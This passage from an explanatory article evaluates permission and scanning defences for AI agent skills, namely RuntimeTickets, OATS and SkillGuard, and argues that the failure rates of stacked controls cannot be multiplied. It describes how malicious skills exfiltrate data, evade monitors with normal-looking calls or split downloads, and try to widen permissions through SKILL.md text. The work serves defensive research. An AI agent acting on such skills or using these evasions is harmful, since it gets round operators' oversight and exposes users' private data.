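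Taneja and Weber describe other harms that their permission system can't detect. One skill sends messages to an address fixed in its text, with no command for the system to examine. Another automates an account while avoiding detection, using tool calls that each look normal. A third gives the agent far more private data than its purpose requires, though no single action is excessive. A scanner that compares the whole skill with its purpose has a better chance of catching these.

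### Permission rules for a single task

Permission enforcement can catch more if its rules come from the current task. Suppose the planner also wants the finished table uploaded to a partner's server, and a malicious skill uploads the customer spreadsheet to that server, where the attacker can read it. A fixed list of approved destinations would allow both uploads.

Gao and colleagues' system, RuntimeTickets, has a language model draft a "ticket" before the task starts. The ticket specifies who may receive data, what the agent may send and how many times. The software accepts the ticket only if it stays within the permissions the operator has already granted, so hostile text in SKILL.md can't widen those permissions. A gate outside the agent then checks each outgoing connection against the ticket, without using a model.

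The researchers compared the tickets with a fixed list in two agent frameworks, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Of the attacks in which the agent tried to send data, the fixed list missed 75.0% and the tickets missed none. The tickets didn't block any harmless runs. In a separate test in Claude Code, *SkillGuard* let data out in 22.2% of attack runs because it classified the commands as shell execution, which its policy allowed.

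These tests were small, since the published percentages imply that they used about 11 of the 60 pairs, and the true rate of blocked harmless runs could be as high as 9.2%. The conditions were also favourable. Each task named the recipient, the file and the permitted amount in advance, which users rarely do. The legitimate uploads were unencrypted so that the gate could check their contents, but most real uploads are encrypted. The falsified distance table could still pass if the gate checked only its format.

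### Clean verdicts and forbidden actions

Taneja and Weber studied skills like the overreaching one in the example. They work for Pheo, which sells OATS, the permission system they tested. Before an agent runs a command, OATS assigns the command to one of 33 classes based on its consequences, such as reading credentials or running downloaded code. If several classes match, OATS uses the most severe. The check uses no language model and takes about 68 milliseconds.

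OATS then checks a record of past approvals for that class of action on that resource. An agent can therefore earn permission to edit documentation in a repository without gaining permission to read passwords there. By default, ten approvals in a row let the agent take that class of action without further approval, and one rejection resets the count to zero. The agent can never earn this permission for thirteen severe classes of action.

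The researchers first applied OATS to the text of 66,192 ClawHub skills. Three scanners and the registry's model-based judge had all rated 29,257 of them clean. Of these, 705 contained instructions for an action in a severe class, usually downloading and running code. One company had published 506, so the practice is less widespread than the total suggests, but 134 other publishers released the rest. The researchers checked 100 of the skills by hand and agreed with OATS on 92. They found no sign of malicious intent in those 92, so the clean verdicts may have been correct.

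Claude Sonnet 5 was then told to install skills that contained such instructions but had been cleared by the registry. The agent had up to four turns per skill, and permitted commands ran in a fresh container. It issued commands for 53 skills and attempted a severe action with 23 of them (43.4%). OATS held or blocked the action in all 23 cases (95% confidence interval 85.2% to 100%).

An earlier version of the paper reported attempts with only 4 of 54 skills. Taneja and Weber now say this figure was too low, probably because the agent's commands hadn't run. In a pilot test without execution, the agent likewise spent its turns checking whether its tools worked and never reached the installation. They had also changed how they selected skills, so they can't attribute the whole difference to the lack of execution. The new result is also stronger evidence for the system, since stopping 4 out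 of 4 attempts would be compatible with a true stopping rate of only 40%.

The perfect score is still less impressive than it looks, because OATS's own classifier apparently determined which commands counted as severe. A dangerous command that it failed to recognise would be missing from the 23. In a separate test with 59 disguised commands, the classifier's detection rate averaged 52% across eight disguise techniques. It caught none of the three that downloaded a program with one command and ran it with another. The test that produced the perfect score also measured how well OATS controls unwanted actions by apparently honest skills, so it doesn't give a detection rate for malicious ones.

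OATS held or blocked commands 170 times, an average of 3.2 interruptions per skill. The researchers calculated how many interruptions would remain if the operator let some classes of action run unattended.

| Operator's policy | Interruptions left | Per skill |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 170 | 3.2 |
| Allow reads, documentation, tests and ordinary shell commands | 25 | 0.5 |
| Allow every class that can earn permission | 25 | 0.5 |

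The last two rows are equal because ordinary shell commands were the only class in these runs that could be granted permission. Allowing them removes 85% of the interruptions, but an attack that splits a download into harmless-looking commands would then probably run without a prompt.

Operators also need to know when a good record justifies fewer approval prompts. If an agent's true failure rate is ε, the chance of N clean actions in a row is (1 − ε)^N. With N = 10, that chance is still 5% when ε is 25.9%, so ten approvals in a row can't rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 in a row. Because each rejection resets the count, an agent that fails 5% of the time would need 392 reviewed actions on average to reach 59. Even then, the record covers only how the agent performs with a reviewer catching its mistakes, not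 how it performs unattended.

Taneja and Weber suggest using the registry's verdict in these decisions, so that a skill with a suspicious rating could never earn unattended permissions, but they haven't tested this. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes relaxing the checks for skills that pass verification. An unverified skill would need approval for every irreversible action, and a verified one only for actions outside its verified manifest. The second approach would avoid more approval prompts, but a malicious skill that wrongly passed verification would also face fewer checks when it ran.

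### Why the published rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the failure rates of two controls is not a reliable way to estimate their combined protection. The best scanner in the AgentTrap tests by Zhuang and colleagues missed 11 of 91 malicious packages, or 12.1%. With SkillGuard running, 20.7% of contextual attacks succeeded. Multiplying these rates would give an estimate that only 2.5% of attacks, or one in 40, get past both.

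This calculation is wrong because the rates come from different skills and measure different things. Only 35.3% of attacks succeeded without SkillGuard, so the 20.7% isn't the share of attacks it failed to stop. A different model could also change the figure a great deal, even with the same permission system.

Even with the same skills and model, the second rate would have to come from the attacks that the scanner missed:

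share that gets past both = share the scanner misses × success rate among those it misses

The success rate among the missed attacks may be much higher than the overall rate, because an attack that looks like normal work can be hard for both controls. Here is an invented example with 100 attacks:

| Kind of attack | Number | Missed by the scanner | Successful against enforcement | Expected to get past both |
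|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 80 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Subtle | 20 | 10 | 13 | 6.5 |
| All | 100 | 12 | 21 | 6.7 |

The totals are close to the published rates, and multiplying them again gives an estimate of 2.5% for attacks that get past both the scanner and enforcement. The share is 6.7%, more than twice that estimate, because 10 of the 12 attacks that the scanner missed are subtle, and 65% of subtle attacks succeed against enforcement. The totals alone are consistent with any share from 0 to 12%.

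Shared weaknesses of this kind are common in other fields. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a similar pattern in defences against prompts that try to make a model misbehave. Among pairs of defences without a guard classifier, 71% of the association between defences disappeared once the researchers accounted for how hard each behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model. *SAGE* (2026) concludes that if some event can disable all of a system's layers together, adding more layers can't guarantee a combined failure rate below the probability of that event.

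Multiplying the rates can also overstate the risk. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Cisco's scanner admitted 18.3% of the malicious skills and SkillGuard let data out in 22.2% of attack runs, which multiply to 4.1%. But the scanner admitted none of the skills that steal data, and the SkillGuard test used almost no other kind. For data theft, the combined rate in this sample would be zero. The scanner admitted half of the skills that destroy or alter files and all of those that disable safeguards, but the researchers didn't run these against SkillGuard.

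Taneja and Weber found that OATS and at least one registry check had both flagged 680 ClawHub skills, compared with the 754 expected if the warnings were independent. The two sets of warnings are therefore almost unrelated. But most of these skills are probably harmless, so the low overlap doesn't show whether the controls miss the same attacks.

To measure the combined protection, researchers would have to scan a set of skills, run those that pass with permission enforcement on, and count how often harm occurs. They would also have to put harmless skills through the same sequence, because each control can block some that the other would allow. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) studies how errors overlap between rule-based and model-based checks on agent actions. A test for skills would also have to include the retrieval step.
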